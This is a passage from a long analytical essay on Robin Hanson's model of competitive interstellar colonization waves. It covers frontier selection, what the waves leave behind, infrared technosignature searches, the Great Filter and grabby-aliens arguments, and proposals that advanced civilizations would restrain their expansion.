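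Without mutation the result is weaker, because selection can favor only the fastest strategy among those that left home, which may be much slower than the fastest possible one. Hanson answered in 2008 that some colonists might want to win the race whatever they had to sacrifice. They would work out the best strategy themselves, as Hanson did with his equations, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. He thought one or two such colonists might suffice, given enough generations. That is plausible for intelligent colonists, but it brings back an assumption about motives, namely that someone cares about winning and builds that aim into seeds that keep it.

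Another list member, David Blenkinsop, called the idea "utter nonsense" and suspected that it rested on a strange assumption that selection could eliminate variation. The idea does not need that assumption at the front, because slower colonists can survive in large numbers without having reached the outermost oases yet. Leitl rejected Hanson's picture of what the wave would leave behind, but agreed that selection at the front would be very strong and would make the colonists there alike.

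Colonists at the front would behave alike but could still have different ultimate goals. One who hoped to fill the universe with music could launch after 27 years like everyone else and start on the music later. Hanson suspected that selection would shape goals too. In October 2000 he argued that adaptability is worth little at the front, because the environment there is simple, unchanging and mostly dead matter. A large seed could carry unneeded traits with almost no disadvantage, but in a small one, he wrote, even "a memory of human desires" might be selected out.

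Other figures from the period suggest that the memory would be a very small burden. With Moravec's 10¹⁵ bits for a human brain and Sandberg's storage density for diamond-like material, a stored brain would weigh about 3.5 micrograms. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) cites payloads proposed in other work, from 500 tonnes down to 30 grams and even 0.8 micrograms. The brain would add about one part in nine million to a 30-gram payload. If the resources needed for a seed rise in proportion to its mass, colonists in the worked example who carried this extra weight across the galaxy, about 100,000 light-years, would finish roughly nine times the Earth–Sun distance behind those who did not. Random differences in the spacing of stars would far outweigh that handicap. Only the tiniest seeds would have to leave the memory out, since a 0.8-microgram payload could not hold it.

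Selection at the front is therefore a much better guide to colonists' behavior than to their values. It removes any value that slows them down, but it has little effect on values they can postpone acting on.

### Whether there are enough generations

Hanson modelled the state that a wave reaches after selection has finished, so his equations describe colonists who all share the same preferences and do not show how long selection takes. He supported the premise by citing William Bainbridge's 1984 computer simulation, in which selection effects appeared even over relatively short distances. By October 2000, Hanson was calling the strength of selection on colonists' preferences "the big question" and asking the list's engineers to estimate how fast resources grow at an oasis, what resources a seed requires, and how often seeds fail. The 2008 essay still described these quantities only in general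 terms.

The worked example suggests that selection could be effective within one galaxy, though not quickly. At 100 light-years per flight, a wave crosses the Milky Way in about 1,000 generations. Colonists who wait a century before leaving fall 100 light-years behind the fastest within 15 generations. Smaller differences take longer to matter, and colonists who leave after 20 years instead of 27 take about 137 generations to fall that far behind.

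In this example, spending on luxury would slow colonists only slightly. Hanson expected colonists at the front to be "rapacious and hardscrapple" and to spend almost nothing on comforts. Suppose instead that each colony gave away half of everything it had gathered just before launching. Its descendants could make up most of the difference by staying two years longer, and their wave would move at 0.436c instead of 0.440c. Halving the number of seeds matters so little because the distance they can fly depends on the logarithm of their number. Selection would still remove these colonists from the front, but they would take about 117 generations, or 27,000 years, to fall 100 light-years behind.

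These results depend on flights being dangerous. If L were 10,000 light-years instead of 10, the best flight would be 100,000 light-years, the whole width of the galaxy. After a million years, colonists who waited a century at each stop would be only about 41 light-years behind the fastest, in a journey of half a million light-years, so selection between them would be very weak. Each colony would also have more than one surviving seed, because no star in the galaxy would be distant enough to use up the surplus.

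Sandberg makes the same contrast in *Space races*. Hanson's colonists make short trips, so they go through many generations and selection has time to work. In an earlier design by Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, a civilization sends probes straight to other galaxies, so there are few generations. Sandberg's hazard estimates suggest that long flights may be feasible. The highest risk he gives for hitting kilogram-sized objects works out at about one collision per 160 million light-years, though he calls the underlying model "somewhat doubtful". Fine dust is much more common, but he thinks shields could probably cope with it at moderate speeds.

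Colonists in a race might not keep to moderate speeds. A faster seed hits dust with more energy, and in one of Sandberg's models its failure rate rises steeply near the speed of light. If going faster were still worthwhile, colonists would accept these losses, making shorter flights and going through more generations. But the gain shrinks near the speed of light. Going from 0.90c to 0.99c takes nearly five times the energy and saves only 9% of the travel time. The number of generations therefore depends on whether seeds start to break up at speeds where going faster is still worthwhile, and nobody knows enough about such craft to say.

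Very fast growth at the oases would also weaken selection. Leitl imagined seeds of well under 100 kilograms that copied themselves in days or weeks. If τ in the worked example is ten days instead of ten years, the fastest wave moves at 0.4998c, and colonists who wait 100 days at each stop advance at 0.4997c. How fast colonists advance then depends almost entirely on their speed in flight, and colonists with very different habits could fly equally fast.

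Selection has even fewer opportunities to act between galaxies. Sandberg reports a calculation by Armstrong that a probe launched at half the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 4 billion light-years away, because the expansion of space gradually reduces its progress. Stopping every billion years to accelerate again would extend this to about 7.5 billion. Even then, a faster strategy would have few generations in which to displace a slower one. Sandberg expects the group that starts with the most resources to win unless a rival surprises it, because it can send the same probes to the same places at a higher speed. If so, that group would control the front, and its goals would still matter.

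## Behind the frontier: what is used up and what astronomers see

After a wave of colonization had travelled for a few thousand years, most of the region it had reached would lie far behind its leading edge, so astronomers searching for signs of colonists would mostly be looking at what the wave had left. Hanson also modelled this interior, and concluded that a wave could already have passed through our region and left nearly all the nearby stars shining as usual. That conclusion depends on whether later colonists would use what the first ones left.

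### How colonists fall behind

Some colonists fall behind the front by chance. Their seeds launch late or fly slightly too slowly, and by the time the seeds arrive, others have taken many of the oases. If Q is the chance that a surviving seed finds a free oasis, a colony with G surviving seeds founds G × Q new colonies on average. Q is close to 1 at the leading edge and falls as a region fills up.

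Hanson assumed that stragglers keep their ancestors' preferences, so they still want descendants as near the front as possible. In a steady wave, their numbers grow, but each generation falls further behind the front and stays longer at its oases. If the hardness of seeds never changes, later generations also send out more seeds, at lower speeds. As congestion rises, colonists try types of oasis that the leaders ignored and put more effort into finding out which oases are still free.

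Colonists never fill every oasis. Behind the front of a steady wave, G × Q is at least 1, so Q, the chance that a landing succeeds, cannot fall below 1/G. If a colony can build at most a million seeds, however long it waits, and one in 100 survives the flight, then G is at most 10,000 and at least one landing in 10,000 must succeed. If seeds choose their targets blindly, at least one oasis in 10,000 must therefore still be free, or ten million systems in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If seeds could recognize a taken oasis 99% of the time, the minimum under Hanson's formula would drop to about one in a million, or 100,000 systems.

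Each colony grows until its growth slows to a cutoff rate, then launches nearly everything it has. A few inhabitants may remain by chance, or because they are part of equipment too bulky to move, such as a seed launcher. If the oasis can then support only slower growth, those who remain will want to leave as soon as possible.

### What the wildfire burns

Hanson compared the wave to a wildfire in the cosmic commons, the unclaimed matter and energy that belongs to whoever arrives first. The kindling is anything that lets a colony grow quickly, such as an asteroid with a good mix of elements and plenty of sunlight. The fire reduces it to "charcoal and ash", which would be worked-out mines, abandoned launchers and other rubbish. The thick trunks, which burn too slowly to catch, are most of a star's light and mass, which colonists could use only after long engineering projects. The fire occasionally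 misses a sapling, such as the solar system, which then has a large quiet region almost to itself.

These colonists will wait for returns, but not for those that arrive behind the front, as a solar collector shell's would, because the shell stays at its star while the front moves away. In the previous section's worked example, colonists at the leading edge launch when their growth has slowed to about 37% a year, so they would abandon a shell that returned 10% a year, even if it would eventually yield far more than all the asteroids together.

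Moravec's interior robots try to prosper where they are, while Hanson's stragglers are still trying to catch up with the front. The two interiors would look very different through a telescope.

### The squatters

Eugene Leitl challenged Hanson's idea of a quiet interior within ten days of the paper's first appearance on the Extropians' list. If colonists had passed through, he asked, where were their artefacts and the "IR holes in the skies"? (IR is infrared, the radiation that warm structures around a star would give off.) Hanson replied that the colonists might not stay long enough to build anything visible.

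Leitl accepted this for the pioneers but not for whoever came next. He argued that mutation would turn some pioneers into "squatters", and that other squatters would soon follow in any case. A single squatter could multiply across a galaxy in a few hundred thousand years, and its metabolism would produce structures on the scale of stars as a side effect. Hanson replied that this "sounds plausible", but that he had not modelled it.

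Hanson acknowledges the problem in the July version of the paper. He allows for several waves, each slower than the last and each using resources that the previous wave left because they grew too slowly. But he argues that a slower wave from the same origin covers much less space. At 79% of the first wave's speed, it would have reached about half the volume, since 0.79³ is 0.49. If the second wave was much slower than that, and the first had not run into waves from elsewhere, most of the colonized region would still be quiet.

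This works over very large distances but poorly inside one galaxy. Suppose the first wave moves at 0.44 times the speed of light and the second at half that speed. At a star 50,000 light-years from the origin, the second wave arrives only about 114,000 years after the first. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for humans to be looking at the sky during that interval. If the waves began a billion light-years away, the quiet would last about 2.3 billion years (ignoring the expansion of space), and it would not take a coincidence for humans to be observing during it.

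Hanson's own reasoning about selection also supports Leitl. A few unusual colonists are enough to change who leads at the front. A few should also be enough to change the region behind it, where anyone content to grow slowly on starlight would find almost all of it unclaimed. The interior would therefore stay quiet only if nearly all stragglers remained in as much of a hurry as their ancestors.

### The evidence in 1998

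Hanson built the model partly to explain why the sky seemed full of unused light and matter, when John Barrow and Frank Tipler had predicted that colonists would exhaust the material resources of every region they crossed. In a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, Jugaku and Nishimura had found that matter at around room temperature intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. Astronomers could also explain stars and dust clouds very well without assuming any interference. Hanson gave less weight to radio silence. A search of 209 stars had found no signal aimed at Earth as strong as the Arecibo radar's, but astronomers had tried only a tiny fraction of the ways someone might transmit.

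The 230 stars fit the model, but they do not test it, because Hanson knew about them when he wrote. He also conceded that nothing in the sky is puzzling if waves of colonization hardly ever start. To separate the two explanations he listed several things that astronomers had not yet looked for:

- At some distance, possibly a very great one, there should be a "wall" of fresh activity where the front is now. Its thickness and speed would follow from how fast colonies grow and how often seeds fail.
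- The resources that support the fastest growth should be missing nearby, with a sharp cutoff in what remains.
- Rubbish should lie where those resources used to be, though less of it if the colonists were good at recycling.
- Wrecked seeds and the exhaust from their engines might still be drifting between the stars.

Each of these predictions is hard to check. The wall might give off little radiation. If the solar system is a sapling that colonists have left untouched, astronomers can't learn from its asteroids what colonists take, so they would have to look for missing asteroids around other stars. They would also need to know which materials allow the fastest growth, and nobody has built a self-replicating probe to find out.

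### Searching for waste heat

Squatters should be much easier to detect than pioneers, because the starlight they used would have to be radiated away as waste heat, mostly in the mid-infrared. NASA's WISE telescope mapped the whole sky at these wavelengths, and astronomers have searched its data for galaxies that are brighter in the infrared than expected from their starlight.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) found that very few galaxies, if any, could contain a civilization using more than 40% of the galaxy's starlight. A later paper from the same project, Griffith (2015), covered about 100,000 galaxies. None turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation, and only 50 were bright enough to be converting over half. Most of the unfamiliar objects the survey found were probably galaxies forming many stars, since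 the dust around young stars gives off a similar glow.

Radio observations help distinguish alien waste heat from star formation. Galaxies that form many stars are bright in both radio and infrared, and the two rise together, while waste heat would add only to the infrared. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) used this difference to remove false positives and concluded that civilizations running on a whole galaxy's light are very rare or do not exist.

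*Project Hephaistos* (2024) searched five million objects for shells around single stars and picked out seven that might have partial Dyson spheres. All were M dwarfs, the smallest and coolest ordinary stars, with more infrared light than any known natural process could easily explain. But WISE's images are blurred over 6 to 12 arcseconds at the relevant wavelengths, so a distant galaxy behind a star can look like part of it. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) notes that radio surveys showed sources slightly to one side of three of the seven stars.

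In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) examined two of the other candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope. Each had a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond away that produced the extra infrared light. A Dyson sphere at the temperature inferred for these stars would appear less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, so the telescope could not have separated it from the star. Another *Project Hephaistos* paper (2026) treats background galaxies as the leading explanation for all seven candidates and three similar stars.

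The original search's estimate of such alignments was too low because of a selection effect. It was based on the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But some stars were on that list only because a galaxy behind them had made them look bright. Applied to all five million stars, the same odds give about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 too high, since other steps in the search would have rejected many of the alignments, but it shows how easily seven could arise by chance.

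These results are strong evidence against squatters who use most of a galaxy's light, at least in the galaxies surveyed. They provide almost no evidence about Hanson's pioneers, who would not use the starlight.

### Searching closer to home

Expansion might also be hard to detect even if the settlers don't leave. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, imagines probes of about 10 kilograms that travel at 1% of light speed and copy themselves slowly. Each would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours to launch, roughly what a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth's orbit receives in nine hours. One civilization could occupy all the stars within its reach in about ten million years, and no infrared survey would detect it.

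Ivliev nevertheless expects such probes to have left something in or near the solar system, and takes the fact that nothing has been found as evidence that no such civilization arose within reach. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, reject that kind of inference. They calculate that a craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed, but point out that systematic searches for probes or their traces have barely begun.

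The traces might also be hard to recognize. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) concludes that signs of asteroid mining would be difficult to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. He considers the Moon a better place to look, because probes that built nuclear reactors there would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. Hanson's prediction about rubbish is therefore still untested, even in our own solar system.

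### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, dated two months after the July paper, Hanson expected colonists to use almost all the matter and energy they could economically reach, even in "backwater" systems like ours. He also expected them to change the appearance of what they occupied, perhaps by enclosing stars or taking them apart within a million years of arrival. Since astronomers see nothing of the kind, he inferred that no civilization has begun a lasting expansion anywhere that would be visible from here.

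Some obstacle must therefore make the path from dead matter to expanding life extremely difficult. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. He listed nine steps along the path, including a suitable star system, the first molecules that reproduce, complex cells, sexual reproduction, animals that use tools, and finally the "colonization explosion". None of some 10²¹ stars seems to have produced expanding life. If every star had the same chance of doing so, it would probably be no more than about one in 10²¹.

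Hanson asked how much of this difficulty humanity has already overcome. He thought our descendants had a better than one in a thousand chance of starting an expansion within the next million years. If so, the earlier steps together must have had odds of about one in 10¹⁸ or worse. If the earlier steps were easy, the difficulty must lie ahead, in something that stops nearly every civilization at our stage. Evidence of independent life elsewhere would therefore be bad news, because it would show that some of the early steps are easier than people had hoped.

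The argument from an empty sky to a Great Filter depends on colonists being visible. If Hanson's July model is right, colonization waves may have crossed the galaxy and left the stars shining, so the ordinary look of the sky would not be evidence of a filter. The argument therefore weakens as it becomes more plausible that the region behind the frontier looks quiet.

### Grabby aliens

Twenty-three years later, Hanson assumed that expanding civilizations would be visible. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a constant speed, change how the space they control looks, and keep it until another grabby civilization displaces them.

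The model begins with a puzzle about when advanced life appears. Suppose that advanced life requires several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With n = 6, the middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so most advanced life should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of it would appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

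Grabby civilizations would explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. If these civilizations will soon occupy nearly all of space, a species like ours can appear only before they arrive.

The model has only three numbers to estimate. The power n is estimated from the timing of major steps in Earth's history. The rate at which grabby civilizations appear is estimated by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin, and their speed is estimated from the absence of any visible ones. In a static universe, a civilization a billion light-years away that expanded at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it arrived, and would usually look much bigger than the full Moon. At 90% of light speed, it would be visible for only about 110 million years. Since nobody sees any, the model implies that grabby civilizations expand at more than half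 the speed of light.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of the universe that grabby civilizations control now | 40–50% |
| Galaxies that each will eventually control | 100,000 to 30 million |
| Time until our descendants could meet one | 200 million to 2 billion years |

Quiet civilizations, which never become grabby, would also be rare. For even one to have existed in our galaxy's past, they would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. For one to be active in the galaxy now, the ratio would have to be more than ten million to one, even if each quiet civilization lasted a million years.

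The 2021 paper cites the 1998 one for its picture of a front that stops, gathers resources and moves on, but leaves out the quiet interior behind it. It assumes that once a grabby civilization controls a region, someone will always control it and it will always look different. Hanson and colleagues argue that using resources tends to change how things look, but admit that such tendencies are "hardly iron laws of nature". They also consider the possibility that the changes are too subtle for astronomers to have noticed. In that case, the lack of visible patches would not be evidence of how fast civilizations expand, and the sky might contain many faint, undiscovered circular borders.

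Even this fallback assumes that humans would know if they lived inside a controlled region. In the 1998 model they might not, since the solar system could be an oasis left untouched after a wave passed. The present date could not then be used to estimate when such civilizations begin, so the 2021 estimates would lose their main data point.

The hard-steps assumption is another weak point. Kipping notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged it. Without it, humans may not be early, and the main evidence for grabby civilizations disappears.

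### What an empty sky can test

Hanson uses selection to predict who will lead if enough varied colonists set out. An empty sky cannot refute this argument, because it is what people would see if nobody had set out. It does count against the combination of three claims: that many civilizations start to expand, that competition drives their descendants to use whatever they can reach, and that such use is visible from far away. At least one of these is probably false, but the observations alone do not show which.

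Kipping's calculation indicates how few civilizations would have to start expanding to fill much of the universe. It assumes that self-replicating probes or something similar spread at a fixed speed, that new waves begin at random at a constant rate, and that none begins before a chosen date. It also assumes that regions the waves have crossed stop producing observers like us, but it doesn't require anyone to see the waves. At a tenth of light speed, with the first waves possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever started a wave. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. The share filled is 1 − e^(−kλ), where λ is the rate at which waves begin and k is a constant, so a tenfold increase in the rate raises the share from 50% to 99.9%.

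That makes expansion look either extremely rare or nearly complete, and human existence does not settle which. Even in a universe that is 99.9% full, everyone who asks the question lives in the remaining 0.1%. Kipping shows that the answer depends on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Under one rule, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from the observers who exist, and their existence is then weak evidence of how full the universe is. Another rule gives more weight to universes with more observers. If observers arise at a rate proportional to λ, this second rule favours a universe that is about 63% full.

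A similar problem affects the infrared surveys. Their galaxies are probably not separate trials, because colonists who could fill one galaxy could probably reach its neighbours, including ours. If the galaxies were separate trials, finding no fully used galaxy among 100,000 would mean, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 33,000 is fully in use. But the whole survey covers only about as many galaxies as the smallest territory in the grabby model, so it may amount to a single observation, and one that nobody here could have made if the region had been colonised.

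More distant galaxies would be a better test, because a wave there might not have had time to reach us. A wall of activity or a circular border among them would be strong evidence for expansion, and its curvature and speed would reveal something about the colonists. Without such a discovery, the sky also fits a universe in which many civilizations could have expanded but nearly all chose not to. But on Kipping's figures, one expanding civilization per million galaxies would already have been enough to fill half the universe.

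## Restraint: whether advanced civilizations would stop growing

In the early 1980s the astronomers Carl Sagan, William Newman and Michael Papagiannis argued that nearly all civilizations might stop growing because selection would remove the expansionists. Hanson later also argued from selection, but he expected it to favor expansionists. If the astronomers were right, the galaxy could be full of intelligent life that has never come near Earth. Their best-known opponent, Frank Tipler, thought that self-replicating probes would have reached every star by now if anyone had ever built them.

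### The Sagan–Tipler dispute

Papagiannis thought the distances between stars would impose limits to growth on every civilization, and that only those that turned from growth to "non-material goals" would survive the resulting crisis. In a 1984 passage that Hanson quotes, Papagiannis expected the galaxy to fill quickly with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

Sagan and Newman began by arguing that a civilization that settles its disputes by violence will not last long once it can destroy itself. One faction with a powerful enough weapon could kill everyone, so they thought restraint had to extend "with very high precision" to every state and every individual. The survivors would be used to living peacefully alongside others. Sagan still made a similar argument in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), writing that the civilizations that survive are those that "place limits on what may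 and what must not be done". The web page *fermi paradox* reproduces the passage.

The two men also expected colonization to be slow. In their 1981 model, colonists drifted outward from one world to the next, a process that the astronomer Frank Drake (1985) compared to the diffusion of a gas. If populations did not grow, the nearest civilization would have to last about 13 billion years, nearly the age of the universe, before its colonists reached Earth. If each population grew until its planet was full, 20 million years would be enough. The slowness came almost entirely from the assumption of zero growth. Tipler's argument does not need that assumption, because a probe copies itself whatever the birth rate at home.

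| | Tipler | Sagan and Newman |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of spreading | Low, because probes build more probes from local material | High, and travel is slow |
| Population growth | Not needed | Zero in a mature civilization |
| Who lasts long enough to spread | Any species whose first probes work | Societies without aggression |
| Why nobody has come here | Nobody else exists | Colonists have not arrived yet, or have left us alone |

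Human history gives the argument from weapons some support, since people built nuclear weapons in 1945 and still have no starship. But selection against violence need not select against expansion. Sending a probe to an empty star attacks nobody, and Max More rejected coercion and looked forward to settling the cosmos in the same document. Sagan and Newman concluded that the societies able to colonize much of the galaxy would be the least likely to practise "aggressive galactic imperialism". That does not rule out peaceful colonists who spread just as far.

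A planet might also survive its weapons because one government had disarmed all the others. That government would have passed Sagan's test without learning mutual respect, and it might well want more territory.

A critic in the online debate magazine Cato Unbound said that Sagan's "political and moral motives were clear". They probably were, since Sagan campaigned against nuclear weapons. But as with the Extropians, having a motive for a belief does not show that the belief is false.

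### Whether one exception is enough

The usual reply to Sagan and Newman is that a single civilization that keeps expanding can fill a galaxy. Jason Wright and colleagues have used the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations of the empty sky that require every civilization to make the same choice, and Kipping traces the objection to the astrophysicist Michael Hart in 1975. If a thousand civilizations each have a 99% chance of staying at home, the chance that all of them do is about one in 23,000. For that chance to reach 90%, each civilization would need a 99.99% chance of staying at home.

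This calculation treats civilizations as independent, but Sagan and Newman were proposing a common cause that acts on the same exceptions the reply relies on. Suppose an aggressive civilization has a 1% chance of destroying itself in each year between its first doomsday weapon and its first interstellar probe. If that period lasts 200 years, 13% of such civilizations survive it, and the reply succeeds easily. If it lasts 2,000 years, only about two in a billion survive. The reply therefore depends heavily on how soon the probes follow the weapons, which nobody knows.

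After the first launches, self-destruction limits expansion much less, because a war in one star system need not reach the next. If nine colonies in ten destroy themselves before launching anything, and the tenth founds twenty more, each colony still founds two on average. A line that starts with a single colony then has about an 8% chance of never dying out. If fifty such lines start independently, the chance that all of them die out is only about 1.4%.

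Colonies might also lose interest in expanding. Geoffrey Landis explored this in 1998 with percolation theory, the mathematics of how things spread through a network with gaps. In his model, each colony either goes on colonizing or stops for good. On a cubic grid, where every site has six neighbours, the expansion dies out if fewer than about 31% of colonies go on. Somewhat above that figure, it continues forever but leaves large empty regions, and Earth could be in one of them. However, the model assumes that each colony chooses independently of its parent. If colonies inherit the urge to expand, those with the urge will make up a growing share of the lines that keep going, and the empty regions will be less likely to last.

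The remaining possibility is that civilizations would police one another. Sagan and Newman thought that a prudent civilization would never build self-replicating probes, because it could not be sure of controlling them, and would try to stop others from building them. One method they suggested was a second kind of probe that preys on the first. Kipping cites a 2019 study by Duncan Forgan which found that such predators generally do little to reduce the number of probes.

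Distance makes the problem worse for the police. If a wave of colonists expands at 0.44 times the speed of light, as in the earlier example, and starts 100 light-years from a police base, the news takes 100 years to reach the base. Police who then set out at 0.9 times the speed of light reach the far side of the wave 413 years after it began, when it is 182 light-years in radius and contains about 100,000 stars. If the colonists travel as fast as the police, the police never catch those on the far side.

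To stop launches reliably, the police would need a post near almost every star, so they would have had to spread through the galaxy first. They might then contain the exceptional civilization, but they would already occupy the galaxy themselves. Sagan and Newman's other suggestion, that colonists deliberately bypassed the solar system because intelligence was evolving here, also requires agreement across the galaxy. Kipping notes that Forgan has called this somewhat contrived, given the size of the galaxy and the speed of light.

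### Slow signals and compact minds

Another argument for staying at home is based on the limits of computing and does not assume moral progress. In a computer that runs at 10 gigahertz, light travels just over an inch per step. Parts farther apart than this cannot exchange signals within a single step. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) presents the conclusion that thinkers who wanted to be both quick and coherent would keep their machinery small.

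The course notes *Matrioshka Brains*, which draw on Sandberg's 1999 paper, give a measure of this:

S = size / (time per step × signal speed).

A human brain is about 10 centimetres across, takes about a millisecond per step, and carries signals at about 100 metres a second, so its S is about 1. A computer with a low S acts as a single unit, but when S is high, one part lacks information about what another is doing. A shell of computers as wide as Earth's orbit, with nanosecond steps and signals at light speed, would have an S of about 10¹².

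A large mind can stay coherent if it thinks slowly. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres could work as one unit at 25 steps a second. This approach becomes impractical between stars, because a message from the Sun to the nearest one takes 4.2 years. In that time, a machine with nanosecond steps would complete as many steps as a neuron firing 100 times a second would in 42 million years.

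The Extropians had argued about this in September 1997. Paul Hughes thought that distant parts of a superintelligence would develop different wills and outlooks before they could consult each other. He considered a single mind the size of a planet very complicated, one the size of the solar system very unlikely, and one that spanned stars impossible. Clemmensen replied that light crosses a star in roughly the time a nerve pulse takes to cross a brain. That is wrong for the Sun, which light takes 4.6 seconds to cross, nearly fifty times as long as even slow signals take to cross a brain. He argued more convincingly that a human mind may itself consist of many interacting parts, so some delay between the parts does not rule out a single mind.

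Sandberg drew a similar conclusion about civilizations. Small, fast units can form larger, slower ones, and he thought a civilization built this way might find that the universe moved "at a convenient speed" even if its individual members found it frozen. This was his answer to people who expect very fast minds to lose interest in the outside world because everything in it would seem to stand still. He did think compactness had advantages. *Concentrated Intelligence* (Sandberg, 2001), a glossary entry for a science-fiction project, describes a mind packed into one dense volume as less flexible than a distributed one but "probably more efficient".

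Bradbury observed in August 1999 that the more a large mind divides itself, the faster its parts would think and evolve. But in a 2006 paper with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, he argued that advanced civilizations would tend to migrate towards the cold outer parts of the galaxy, where computing takes less energy.

Light delay limits the size of one mind but has little bearing on how many minds there will be. It removes one motive for expansion, the wish to make oneself larger, because a colony light-years away could never be part of the same quick train of thought. Someone who wanted more minds, or more of anything else, could still send out a compact mind, even if they never heard from it again.

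A mind that stays at home may also want other stars' matter. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, Steve Harris argued that a cluster of minds would eventually outgrow its own star. Since light delay prevents it from spreading its thinking over several stars, it could import deuterium and carbon from its neighbours' giant planets. Another commenter pointed out that the most information an object can hold rises with the square of its mass. Only a black hole reaches this limit, and nobody knows how to use one as memory. If someone learned how, two stars' worth of matter would hold twice as much information in one black hole as in two, which would give a compact mind another reason to collect all the matter it could.

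### Transcension and the case against empires

The futurist John Smart took the argument for compactness furthest. In his 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis*, he noted that each generation of computing uses less space, time, energy and matter per operation. He expected civilizations to follow this trend inward until they lived in something like a black hole and had, in effect, left the visible universe. Because time passes slowly near a black hole, they would experience only a short wait before black holes merged and they met other civilizations. Smart also thought advanced civilizations would avoid colonizing or broadcasting, because either would make younger civilizations more alike and leave less to learn from them.

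Smart's hypothesis is that advanced civilizations would not want to expand. Its weak point is the inference that because components get smaller, the total will too. Computers have shrunk enormously since the 1960s, and people have responded by building so many more of them that the industry now uses far more energy and material. The hypothesis also requires every civilization to turn inward, but nothing in Smart's account would stop a minority that preferred to travel.

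Ćirković's 2008 paper *Against the Empire* also argued against the assumption that advanced civilizations would want to keep expanding. It contrasted empire-like civilizations, which keep adding territory, with city-states, which improve what they already have. Ćirković thought city-states more likely, because expansion beyond some critical size would "undermine efficiency" by making communication slow, limited and noisy. A reader on Overcoming Bias replied that this seemed to limit only the rate of expansion, since it was hard to believe that a given amount of computronium would always be better than twice as much.

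In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a later reply to Émile Torres, Ćirković defended part of his view. He argued that life fills every available niche because natural selection has favoured organisms that do so, but that intelligence itself has no such tendency. Minds that no longer depend on genes might therefore lose it.

Ćirković is probably right about intelligence. But selection requires only lasting differences that affect who ends up with the territory, and these need not be genetic. He relies on this himself elsewhere in the reply, when he compares a machine that maximizes paperclips with one that maximizes spaceships. He expects the second to win any conflict and to "fill the universe with its spaceship-maximizing values". By the same reasoning, an expanding civilization would have the advantage over a contented city-state. He also defends space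 colonization in general, and considers communication delays of years or decades comparable to those in ancient empires.

### Sustainable growth

Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed the "sustainability solution" in 2009. Drawing on human experience with resources on Earth, they suggested that exponential or other rapid growth may be impossible to sustain on the scale of a galaxy. Other civilizations might then have grown slowly and never spread far, or have spread quickly and collapsed. Unlike Smart, they allowed that civilizations may want to expand, but they questioned whether civilizations could keep expanding.

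Sandberg's calculation that growth cannot outpace the cube of time supports the premise of the sustainability solution. But a civilization does not need rapid growth to fill a galaxy. Expanding from one star to 100 billion in ten million years takes average growth of 0.00025% a year, or one doubling about every 270,000 years. A society growing that slowly would hardly notice it, and ten million years is only about 0.2% of Earth's age. The sustainability solution can explain why no fast-growing civilization has arrived. It can explain why no slow-growing one has only if colonies collapse more often than they found new ones, or if civilizations stop growing completely.

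### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that advanced civilizations are mostly aestivating, meaning that they are dormant until the universe cools. By Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. The radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 K, and roughly another trillion years of cosmic expansion will cool it to a few times 10⁻³⁰ K. A civilization that saved its energy until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits with it, which would be a strong reason to wait if it wanted to compute as much as possible.

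The idea attracted a good deal of attention. Wiblin and Harris (2018) published a podcast interview with Sandberg, *Where are the aliens?*, in May of that year, and in April 2019 they added a note that a new paper strongly disputed the theory's physics. That paper was by Charles Bennett, who had shown that any computation can run reversibly, together with Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. They found that Sandberg and his co-authors had assumed that a computer can get rid of entropy only by releasing it as heat into the cosmic background. But the universe today contains vast amounts of matter and energy far from equilibrium, and a computer can transfer its entropy to them instead. Erasing one bit then uses up one bit of this disequilibrium whatever the background temperature, so aliens gain nothing by waiting for the universe to cool.

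The objection refutes the factor of 10³⁰, and with it the main reason for sleeping. Even if the original physics had been right, an aestivating civilization would have postponed only using resources, not claiming them, because cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach. *The current era is the only chance of setting up game rules* outlines how a civilization could process the most information, starting with an "age of expansion" by self-replicating probes. It estimates that about 6×10⁵¹ kilograms of ordinary matter are still within reach, compared with 2×10⁴⁵ kilograms for a civilization that stays within one supercluster of galaxies. A civilization that slept first and expanded later could end up with only about a three-millionth of the matter it could have had.

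## Property and coordination: whether the race could be prevented

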